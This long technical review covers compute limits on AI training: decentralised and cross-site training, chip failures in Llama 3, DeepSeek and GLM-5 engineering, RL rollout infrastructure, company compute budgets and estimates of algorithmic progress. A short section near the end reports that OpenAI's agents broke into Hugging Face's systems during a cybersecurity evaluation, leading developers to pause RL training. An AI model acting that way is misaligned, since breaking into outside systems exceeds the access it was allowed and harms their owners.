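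The differences are small and go in both directions, so they may well be due to chance. In the failure simulation, each of 1.2 million chips failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. The decoupled version spent 88% of its time on useful steps, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even with software that let ordinary training continue on the remaining chips.

When Douillard and colleagues mixed two generations of chips and combined results as soon as any one group reported, a small model's average image score fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Waiting briefly for more groups before combining results brought the score back to 37.0% without leaving any chips idle.

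Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which shows that the method works over real distances as well as in simulation. But the 5-billion-parameter run took about 3e22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the example run, and many of the tests are too easy to reveal a loss of more advanced abilities. There is good evidence that a company can train one model across a few sites at this scale. We still have to extrapolate to frontier scale, but the trend is favourable, since Douillard and colleagues found that the method compared better with ordinary training as models grew.

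### Training over the public internet

Volunteers and small companies have used related methods to train models on computers all over the world. Home connections are too slow for ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years with that method at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and 8-bit numbers. Its computers alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of synchronising. Epoch AI judged the finished model about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which had used a similar amount of compute, so decentralised training doesn't seem to have reduced its quality much. However, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes synchronisation as sensitive to slow or failed computers.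 The paper tests a version in which the copies agree only approximately, on models with up to about a billion parameters.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest of these models so far, which has 72 billion parameters. Anyone could contribute computers to its training. On seven standard tests, it was competitive with centrally trained models such as LLM360 K2 and Meta's LLaMA models, though those models are far behind the 2026 frontier.

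DiLoCo requires each participant to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers once models are large. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) avoids this by having each computer train only some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The method produced a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate chips with 48 gigabytes of memory each. It also produced 7- and 9-billion-parameter models that matched centrally trained equivalents.

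Pipeline parallelism also reduces the memory each participant needs, and it suits slow links better as models grow. Doubling a model's width quadruples the arithmetic per layer but only doubles the data passed between layers. *Agora* (2026) used this method to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, with 330 contributors joining and leaving over 40 days. The run took about 2.6e22 FLOP, which nineteen H100s at 40% utilisation could have done in the same time.

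Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because small companies and volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips. It expects techniques for saving bandwidth to keep improving.

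### Why rollouts need less networking

A group of chips with its own copy of the model can generate a rollout without contacting any other group. It only has to send back the text and the score, and a 14,000-token rollout is less than 100 kilobytes. The one large transfer is the new parameters, 800 gigabytes for the example model, which each group receives after an update. Only chips within the same group need fast links to each other.

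The groups can keep writing rollouts with the old parameters until the new ones arrive. This usually lasts two to five updates, according to Epoch AI, and lasted up to eight in Khatri and colleagues' runs. On a link of 5 gigabits per second, a new copy of the example model takes 21 minutes to arrive and is used for another 21 while the next one arrives, so it is 42 minutes old when it is replaced. If the rollouts may be eight updates out of date, the training chips can update the model about every five minutes, ignoring the time it takes to write the rollouts. By comparison, ordinary pre-training needs an exchange every six seconds.

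Prime Intellect tested this approach in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. The run used more than 800 computers spread over the internet, and generating rollouts took four times as much compute as updating the model. The software discarded groups of rollouts in which every attempt had the same score, which increased generation's share of the compute.

The chips that update the model still have to exchange gradients, so they need the same kind of network as in pre-training. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, only a fifth of the chips did this work. A developer that moves compute from pre-training to RL could therefore put most of the additional chips at other sites with ordinary connections. Even so, Prime Intellect trained its larger successor model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised cluster.

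## What published training runs report about their limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left chip failures out of their calculation of the network limit, but failures are among the main difficulties developers describe in large runs. Developers also report slow links, unstable training, a shortage of useful data, and chips that sit idle during RL. The most important problem depended on the chips a developer had and the kind of model it trained.

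### Llama 3.1 405B: interruptions on 16,000 chips

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, in 2024. Its training run lost little efficiency when Meta added chips. Utilisation was 43% on 8,000 chips and 41% on 16,000, so twice the chips did about 1.9 times as much useful work. Because Meta kept the total batch the same, each copy of the model had half as many tokens to process per step on 16,000 chips.

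Failures were a bigger problem. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. All the chips take part in every step of ordinary training, so a single failure can stop the whole run, which must then restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused around 60% of the unexpected interruptions, while network switches and cables caused 8%. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times.

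Counting interruptions understates network trouble, because a bad link can slow a run without stopping it. Meta found that one slow chip could hold back thousands of others while appearing to work normally. *TrainMover* (2024) cites figures from Falcon, another research project, in which network problems slowed 40 to 50% of large training jobs by an average of 15 to 35%.

Throughput during the run also varied by 1 to 2% over the day because the chips slowed down when the air was warmest. When thousands of chips paused or resumed together, the data centre's power use changed suddenly by tens of megawatts, which strained the grid. Meta expected these swings to remain a problem for larger models.

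Like Meta, ByteDance had to restart training often. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a ByteDance run on more than 10,000 GPUs needed over 100 recoveries in several weeks. ByteDance also reported 55.2% utilisation when training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. Utilisation depends on the model and on how fast the chips compute relative to their links, as well as on the network, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean that ByteDance's network was better than Meta's.

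### Meta's software for more than 100,000 chips

If chips fail as often as they did for Llama 3, a cluster of 100,000 chips will stop unexpectedly about every half hour. Meta reported 90% useful time for the Llama 3 run, so each interruption delayed training by at most about 17 minutes on average. The same delay every half hour could waste more than half of the larger cluster's time. A developer with that many chips has to restart much faster or keep training without the failed ones.

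For Llama 4, Meta worked on both starting training jobs faster and keeping them running when chips fail. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes new communication software that made a training job start up to 11 times faster on 96,000 GPUs. Meta also changed how the chips share the model. Previously, each chip held a part of the model that no other chip had, so training could not easily continue without it. Now each group of about 4,000 chips holds a complete copy. When a chip fails, only its group stops, which is 4% of a 100,000-chip cluster, and the other groups keep averaging their gradients. The stopped group can rejoin after it is repaired. This resembles Decoupled DiLoCo, except that Meta's groups still exchange gradients at every step.

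A cluster of this size also needs several buildings, and messages take longer the farther they travel. A message between racks in the same zone of a building takes 7 times as long as one between two GPUs in the same rack. Between zones it takes 15 times as long, and between buildings 30 times. Bandwidth between zones is also limited. If all the chips in a zone sent data out of it at once, the links could carry only about 36% of the traffic, and Meta had already raised that share from 14% for Llama 3.

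Nvidia's standard software used the long links poorly because it cut data into chunks of 128 to 512 kilobytes, too small to keep a link full when each message took so long to arrive. It also copied the data into a separate area of memory before sending it, which occupied some of the GPU processors needed for arithmetic. Si and colleagues had the network read directly from one chip's memory and write directly into another's, which made medium-sized transfers 1.09 to 2.7 times faster.

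Together, the changes shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%. A developer would need about 14% more chips to get the same gain, even if the extra chips added no communication. So the network was limiting training before the changes, but part of the limit came from software that Meta could rewrite without buying new links.

### DeepSeek-V3: a model designed around slow links

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, faced a tighter network limit with far fewer chips. It trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The run used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export controls. An H800 does about as much arithmetic per second as an H100, but the links between H800s in the same server are less than half as fast as those between H100s. DeepSeek's technical report (2024)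 puts the usable speed of these H800 links at 160 gigabytes per second, compared with 50 between servers.

Pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours, or less than two months. It needed 3.3e24 FLOP by the usual rule, so the chips averaged roughly 35% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a little below Llama 3's range. But DeepSeek did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process twice as fast, so the run used less of the hardware's capacity than the 35% suggests.

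The main problem was expert parallelism. Each layer of V3 has 256 experts to choose from, and each token uses eight of them. DeepSeek spread the experts over eight servers, and the data for a token had to travel to its experts and back at every layer. Without special measures, these transfers would have taken about as long as the arithmetic itself. DeepSeek reduced the cost in several ways:

- The model could send a token to experts on at most four servers. The data crossed the slow network once for each server, and the faster links inside the server then passed it on to the right chips.
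- The software worked on two pieces of the batch at once, so the chips could do arithmetic for one while exchanging data for the other.
- DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training, since this is the method that needs the most data exchange.

The links inside each server are 3.2 times as fast as the network between servers, so a token can be sent to an average of about 3.2 experts on each server in the time it takes to reach that server. V3 limited each token to four servers, so it could have used up to 13 experts per token without increasing communication time, but it used eight.

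DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processors to manage communication, which left 15% fewer for arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) recommends that hardware makers build separate units for communication and combine the links within and between servers into one network.

The design also suits the H800 more than other chips. *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai's paper on another mixture-of-experts model, notes that DeepSeek chose V3's number of attention heads, which compute attention in parallel, to fit the H800's balance of arithmetic and memory speed. Z.ai used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which reduced the arithmetic needed to generate each token.

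V3 is good evidence that slow links need not leave most of a cluster idle if engineers design the model around those links. But it used only an eighth as many chips as Llama 3, so it doesn't show that the same methods would work on a much larger cluster of H800s.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: more compute was not the best use of effort

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far. In a company podcast that April, staff who had trained it said compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but data limited parts of GPT-4.5's training. They expected the next large gains to depend on algorithms that learn more from the same text. They also needed more chips than any one of their clusters contained, so they spread the run over several clusters.

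The staff had direct knowledge of the run, but OpenAI did not publish the run's chip count, token count or utilisation, so outsiders cannot check how severe the data shortage was. The staff's account fits the pre-training experiments, in which more compute brings smaller gains once new text runs short.

GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute, although each earlier model in the series had used much more than the last. Epoch attributed the decrease to RL, which was still a small part of total training compute and offered larger gains per additional chip than scaling up pre-training again.

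Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, a year and a half of improvement came from post-training, meaning all training after the pre-training stage. SemiAnalysis has many industry contacts, but the claim is not a disclosure by OpenAI.

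They also report that OpenAI had pre-training problems that it has since fixed, and that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from larger pre-training runs in the same period. This weakens the case that the whole industry had run out of useful text by 2025. OpenAI may have reached the limit earlier because of its own data or methods. GPT-5 is stronger evidence that RL was underused than that pre-training had stopped working.

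### The growth of RL from a few percent

DeepSeek published one of the few exact figures for RL. It made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training V3's pre-trained model with RL alone, without first training it on worked examples. RL raised the share of AIME 2024 math competition problems the model solved on the first attempt from 15.6% to 71.0%. Khatri and colleagues put the compute used at 100,000 H800 chip-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training compute.

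That percentage compares chip time. If RL achieved half the utilisation of pre-training, it used about 2% as many operations. Either way the amount was small. Soon afterwards, the longest of Khatri and colleagues' own research runs took as many chip-hours, on faster chips.

Frontier developers increased RL compute much faster than total compute. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and Khatri and colleagues cite a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. xAI described Grok 4's RL as running at the scale of pre-training when it released the model in July 2025. The companies gave these increases as multiples, without amounts in FLOP, so the figures show how fast RL compute grew more clearly than how much each model used.

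Other developers were slower to increase post-training compute. Kourabi and Patel estimate that post-training for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took less than 5% as much compute as pre-training when the model came out, and that Google used more for Gemini 3. In January 2026 they estimated around 5% for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.

When RL used 4 or 5% as much compute as pre-training, developers probably had more to gain from extra RL than from extra pre-training, provided they had suitable tasks. In the chess experiments, the best split gave RL 20 to 28% of total compute, which is 25 to 39% as much as pre-training. A tenfold increase from R1-Zero's level would bring RL to about that range. A second tenfold increase would make RL almost four times as large as pre-training, so it would need the large increase in total compute that Ord warned of.

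### Two pre-training runs from 2026

DeepSeek and Z.ai published detailed reports on newer models in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. The table compares the larger one (V4-Pro) and Z.ai's GLM-5 with the earlier runs. The compute figures for the three mixture-of-experts models come from the usual rule.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
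|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8e25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8e24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7e24 |

V4-Pro used about a quarter of Llama 3.1's compute but twice as much text. Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic per token, so they can process more text with the same compute. If DeepSeek increased V4-Pro's compute 100-fold and kept the same ratio of tokens to active parameters, it would need 330 trillion tokens. A developer that saves compute this way can therefore run out of data sooner.

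DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on batches of up to 94 million tokens, six times as large as Meta's. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, increasing the batch from 4 million to 94 million tokens would raise the network limit more than 500-fold. It is less clear how much DeepSeek gained from each token. A developer may choose a batch above the critical size to keep its chips busy, and older estimates of the critical size may not apply because DeepSeek used Muon, a newer method of updating the parameters.

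Training was also unstable. The loss jumped repeatedly, and going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, seemed to make these values more extreme. Two changes kept the run stable. The first capped the extreme values. The second had the router use slightly older parameters than the rest of the model when choosing experts, so that errors in the two could less easily reinforce each other. The second change made each step about 20% slower, so the software switched it on only after the loss jumped and later switched it off.

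DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why these methods work. Meta had seen few such jumps with Llama 3.1 405B, which has no experts or router. So designs that save compute can create problems that more chips, text or bandwidth wouldn't solve.

### When faster links stop helping

*DeepSeek-V4* gives a simple rule for how much bandwidth expert parallelism needs. When a token goes to an expert, the chips have to move 3 × h bytes and do 6 × h × d operations, where h is the width of the model's layers and d is the width of the expert. Communication can hide entirely behind arithmetic if

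chip speed / link speed ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d

For V4-Pro, d is 3,072, which gives 6,144 operations per byte, so each gigabyte per second of link speed supports about 6.1 trillion operations per second. An H100 running at its peak 16-bit speed would need about 160 gigabytes per second. Its links inside a server are fast enough, but 50 gigabytes per second between servers would support less than a third of that peak.

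Bandwidth therefore limits a model like V4-Pro when much of the expert traffic has to leave the server or rack, but not when the experts sit on chips with fast links. Developers can also make the experts wider, which increases the arithmetic done per byte sent. DeepSeek advises chip designers to aim for this balance between arithmetic and bandwidth instead of adding as much bandwidth as possible. For V4, it dropped V3's restriction on how many servers a token could reach and divided the work differently. It also halved the traffic from the experts' gradients by sending them as 16-bit numbers.

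Once better software kept arithmetic, memory and links all busy at the same time, electrical power became a limit. The chips reached their maximum power and automatically slowed down. DeepSeek names this as one of the main limits on performance and asks for chips with more power to spare.

Z.ai limited the expert traffic in GLM-5 by reducing the number of layers to 80, even though it doubled the model's total size.

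### RL in 2026: slow rollouts and busy ordinary computers

Z.ai's account of RL for GLM-5 is mostly about the time training chips spend waiting. Z.ai trained the model on tasks such as fixing software, in which it writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. If the training chips wait for every attempt in a batch to finish, the time per update depends on the slowest attempt rather than on how many tokens the cluster can generate per second.

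*GLM-5* describes several remedies. As in PipelineRL, one group of chips writes rollouts without stopping while another updates the model. Z.ai used 8-bit numbers to write tokens faster. It also let the model predict several tokens at once, which helps most when only a few slow rollouts remain. Separate chips read long inputs so that this work wouldn't delay other rollouts.

Letting the two groups of chips run independently also wastes compute. Z.ai discards attempts that began too many updates ago, so some of the longest and most compute-intensive ones are never used for training. It also discards attempts that fail because the test computer crashed, which would otherwise be counted as the model's mistakes.

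Small software differences caused a sharper failure in GLM-5's training. The model saves compute on long texts by selecting which earlier tokens to pay attention to. When Z.ai used fast selection software that could give slightly different results each time, performance collapsed after only a few RL updates. Z.ai switched to a slower program that always made the same selection for the same input. Khatri and colleagues had found a milder form of the problem, in which small numerical differences lowered the best performance a run could reach.

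DeepSeek had similar waits and also had to share its chips among many jobs. Its scheduler can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one. Restarting interrupted rollouts from scratch would bias the model toward shorter responses, because short rollouts are more likely to finish before the next interruption. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a system that avoids this by saving each token as the model writes it, so a rollout can continue from where it stopped.

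Tasks that use tools also need ordinary computers. DeepSeek runs each attempt in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can execute programs. One of its clusters handles hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. The company had to reduce the memory and processor time each sandbox used to fit enough of them on its machines. A developer without enough ordinary processors or memory to run the tasks could therefore have idle accelerators.

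DeepSeek and Z.ai both found it hard to train one model on many kinds of task. DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialists in fields such as math and programming, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. This model writes its own rollouts, and the specialists supply a target for every token, so it gets much more feedback than it would from one score per rollout. DeepSeek says this avoids the decline in performance that often results from training on all the tasks together. Z.ai trained GLM-5 in successive RL stages. Later stages could weaken skills learned in earlier ones, so Z.ai ended with a similar imitation stage to recover them.

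The choice of tasks mattered as much as their number. Z.ai kept math and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that training on problems a model already solves helps little. But a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use for identifying problems that are hard but solvable.

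These accounts show where chips sat idle more clearly than how much the idle time slowed progress, because neither company trained the same model at full scale both with and without its improvements.

### How companies divide their compute

The reports concentrate on final runs, which took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. With the cost of running models for users included, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $7 billion on compute that year, which divides roughly as follows:

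| Use | Spending | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data and other research | $4.5 billion | 64% |
| Running models for users | $2 billion | 29% |

In 2024, doubling the size of every final training run would have cost OpenAI another $0.5 billion, or a ninth of what it spent on other research. So the price of chip time alone did not prevent larger runs. A larger run would still have needed many chips, connected by fast links, to be available at the same time, and OpenAI would have had to give up some experiments.

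Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals don't show whether the split between research and serving users has changed.

RL makes it harder to measure how compute is divided between training and serving users. Generating rollouts and answering users are both inference, and the same chips can do either. A company can move chips from RL to customers during the day and back at night, or use records of one kind of work to train for another. When user demand rises, RL is therefore likely to run short of chips sooner than a pre-training run with a large connected cluster reserved for months.

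The published cost of a final training run can understate what it cost to develop the model. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. If V3's final run took 12% of research compute, as Epoch AI found for final runs at Z.ai, all the research compute would have cost about $47 million.

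Technical reports describe only a few of the experiments behind a model. Z.ai tested four more efficient forms of attention by continuing to train a 9-billion-parameter model on 190 billion tokens with each. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, each test took about 1e22 FLOP, so the four together used 0.6% as much compute as GLM-5's pre-training. Yet if final runs make up 12% of research spending, the rest costs about seven times as much. Most of that other work is unpublished, including failed runs and abandoned ideas. A shortage of compute for experiments could therefore slow a company for months without being mentioned in an account of its final run.

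The companies with the largest runs publish the least, so outsiders have to rely on occasional remarks by staff and estimates by analysts. V4-Pro's pre-training used about a fiftieth of the compute of the largest runs of 2025. The detailed reports are most useful for showing how engineers deal with particular shortages, such as slow links or idle chips, but they may understate problems that appear only at the largest scale.

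### Runs that developers paused for safety

Developers can also pause training even when they have all the chips, text and tasks it needs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI later paused RL training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI also paused training with tools for its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

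## Statistical studies of how much progress comes from compute

Company reports describe one model at a time, so researchers estimate how much of the field's progress came from compute by comparing many models from different years. They collect each model's test results, training compute and release date, then divide the improvement into gains from more compute and gains from algorithmic progress.

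### Separating compute from better methods

Suppose a developer trains two models with the same recipe. One uses 1e24 FLOP and scores 50 on a test, and the other uses 1e25 FLOP and scores 60, so ten times the compute is worth 10 points. A year later, a new model also uses 1e25 FLOP but scores 65. Of its 15-point gain over the first model, 10 points come from compute and 5 from better methods. Gaining those 5 points through compute alone would have taken 10^(5/10), or about 3.2, times as much compute, so algorithmic progress that year was about 3.2-fold.

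This figure depends heavily on how many points extra compute adds. If ten times the compute had added only 6 points, better methods would account for the other 9 of the 15 points, and algorithmic progress would be 10^(9/6), or 32-fold. Compute's share of the improvement would fall from two thirds to two fifths, while the yearly rate of algorithmic progress would rise tenfold.

Compute's contribution to progress is hard to measure without models trained using the same methods. If compute grew by the same multiple every year, each newer model would have both more compute and newer methods, and researchers could not determine statistically how much of the progress came from each. They therefore have to rely on models that used more or less compute than the trend for their year.

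### Two estimates of the yearly rate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Over roughly a decade, models became about 22,000 times more efficient, while the compute they used grew about ten-million-fold. Measured in powers of ten, algorithms contributed 4.3 and compute contributed 7, or about three fifths of the combined growth.

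Tests become too easy within a few years, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty, and the parameter s sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Models that took different tests can be compared because other models' results link the tests. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

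Ho and colleagues then modelled capability as

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the value of compute and b the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year.

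The three families give very different rates. The last column of the table adds a calculation of compute's share of progress, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year and so adds k × ln 5 to capability:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | Compute's share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 49% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 55% |
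| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 33% |

Given the statistical uncertainty, the yearly gain could be anywhere from none to 50-fold. Compute's share varies less, from a third to just over half. But each family has only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why compute seemed to help Llama 3.1 so little.

Compute explains some individual advances much less well. GPT-5 was 0.56 points more capable than GPT-4.5, although it probably used less training compute. At the average value of k, a gain that large from compute alone would have required 28 times as much. Much of the gain came from RL and longer reasoning, and the formula doesn't count the compute used for reasoning when the model answers users.

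### Why the estimates range so widely

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the lead author of both studies, reviewed the published estimates, whose uncertainty ranges run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

Some estimates track the least compute needed to reach a chosen level of capability, which can leave only a few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements kept falling at that rate for a year, the improvement would be an implausible 240-million-fold. Developers also rarely disclose training compute, especially for recent models and for post-training, so many of the compute figures are themselves estimates.

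Ho's 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, one of the economists who studied how far researchers can replace compute, argued that correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress up to nine times slower. If small developers attract attention only when their methods are unusually good, the fit underestimates the value of compute and overestimates the contribution of algorithms. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit overestimates the value of compute instead.

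Ho's own best guess is tenfold progress a year, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. But he finds this hard to reconcile with how little the algorithms seem to have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would imply about a million-fold gain between two models with broadly similar designs. He suggests two explanations: some improvements save more compute in larger runs, and much of the progress came from better data.

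### Improvements that need scale

The usual fits assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tried allowing for changes in the scaling exponents, which set how steeply the loss falls as model size and data grow, but the estimated changes were negligible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

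The researchers started with a small Transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, and changed one part at a time: activation functions (which transform the numbers inside the network), the way the model represents word order, normalisation (which keeps those numbers in a stable range), and learning-rate schedules and optimizers (the rules for updating parameters). Most changes saved less than half the compute. The combined saving, including the switch from an older design called an LSTM, was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold. Combining savings measured separately can therefore exaggerate progress.

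Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. One was a modern Transformer, another had four parts changed back to older versions, and the third was an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. They also compared two optimizers. The optimizers and the two Transformers had nearly the same scaling exponents, so those improvements saved a roughly constant fraction of compute. They did not test each of the four parts separately across sizes. The LSTM improved more slowly with compute:

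Transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss above the floor = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

An LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a Transformer that uses compute C. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a loss of 3.4 above the floor to 29-fold at a loss of 2.5.

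This makes it impossible to divide progress cleanly between compute and algorithms. The table extends the two formulas to 1e22 FLOP, far beyond the experiments:

| Loss above the floor | 1e16 FLOP | 1e22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

Suppose a developer starts with the small LSTM and ends with the large Transformer. Compute accounts for 63% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale if the developer adds compute before changing the design, and 88% if it changes the design first. Both figures are correct, and they differ because part of the improvement appears only when the developer makes both changes.

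How developers split compute between model size and data also mattered more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, without running a new experiment, that switching from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to Hoffmann and colleagues' cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets. This assumes that developers had followed the advice.

At that budget, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Switching to the Transformer contributed 352-fold, the better split 3.7-fold and everything else about 2.6-fold. The first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 1e16 FLOP, all the improvements together might give a gain of only about 20-fold, so a developer with little compute would have gained much less from the same ideas.

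Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue without any new ideas. If developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold. A forecast based on the LSTM comparison would attribute the 63% annual growth to algorithms, even though it would stop if compute stopped growing.

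The size of this effect is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated about five orders of magnitude from runs that took three days on eight older Nvidia V100 chips. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain at 2023 budgets would be about 485-fold or 36,000-fold, even with the results at 1e16 FLOP held fixed. More careful tuning could also improve the LSTM. The two scale-dependent improvements still made up most of the gain in these checks. Scale therefore probably matters a great deal for historical progress, but the study stops at 2023 and excludes RL. Ho wrote in 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

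### How much algorithmic progress is better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the measured gains come from better data. Developers once trained models on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now process text heavily and add synthetic text suited to the tasks they want models to do. He thinks better data also helped RL succeed, because it made pre-trained models good enough to earn some reward from the start.

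Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven model recipes with seven public collections of text, all from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They trained models with up to 1e19 FLOP and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. The best data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score 12-fold compared with the 2019 data, and the best recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

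The product of these savings is about 44-fold. But when Patel and Han changed both the recipe and the data, efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the combined saving was much smaller than the product of the separate ones.

Data may matter less in larger runs. Small models have little capacity, so poor text does them more harm, while large models may benefit from text that a strict filter would remove. Many of the model improvements were also designed to keep large runs stable, which was of little use at 1e19 FLOP. The results also depend on the choice of tests. Training on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers and computer code, gave worse results than training on a much smaller set of web pages linked from Reddit, probably because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.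 Patel and Han showed that data can be the larger source of gains in small runs, but they did not measure its share at the frontier.

Some of the compute that better data appears to save was used on another model. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. A study that counts only the smaller model's compute would record a more than 30-fold saving but leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, but developers don't always disclose how they made their training data.

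### Compute as an input to research

Developers need compute to discover better methods as well as to train models with them. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, conflict, but both rest on how companies respond to prices:

compute per researcher ∝ (wage / price of compute)^σ

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and companies use 380 times as much of it per researcher, σ is 2.58. If the number of near-frontier experiments per researcher hardly changes when their relative price does, σ is close to zero. The estimate near zero is probably better for research on scale-dependent methods, because small experiments can miss most of the benefit of those methods. But both estimates assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs. If a new method made compute more useful, companies would also buy more of it,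 and the formula would wrongly count this as substitution.

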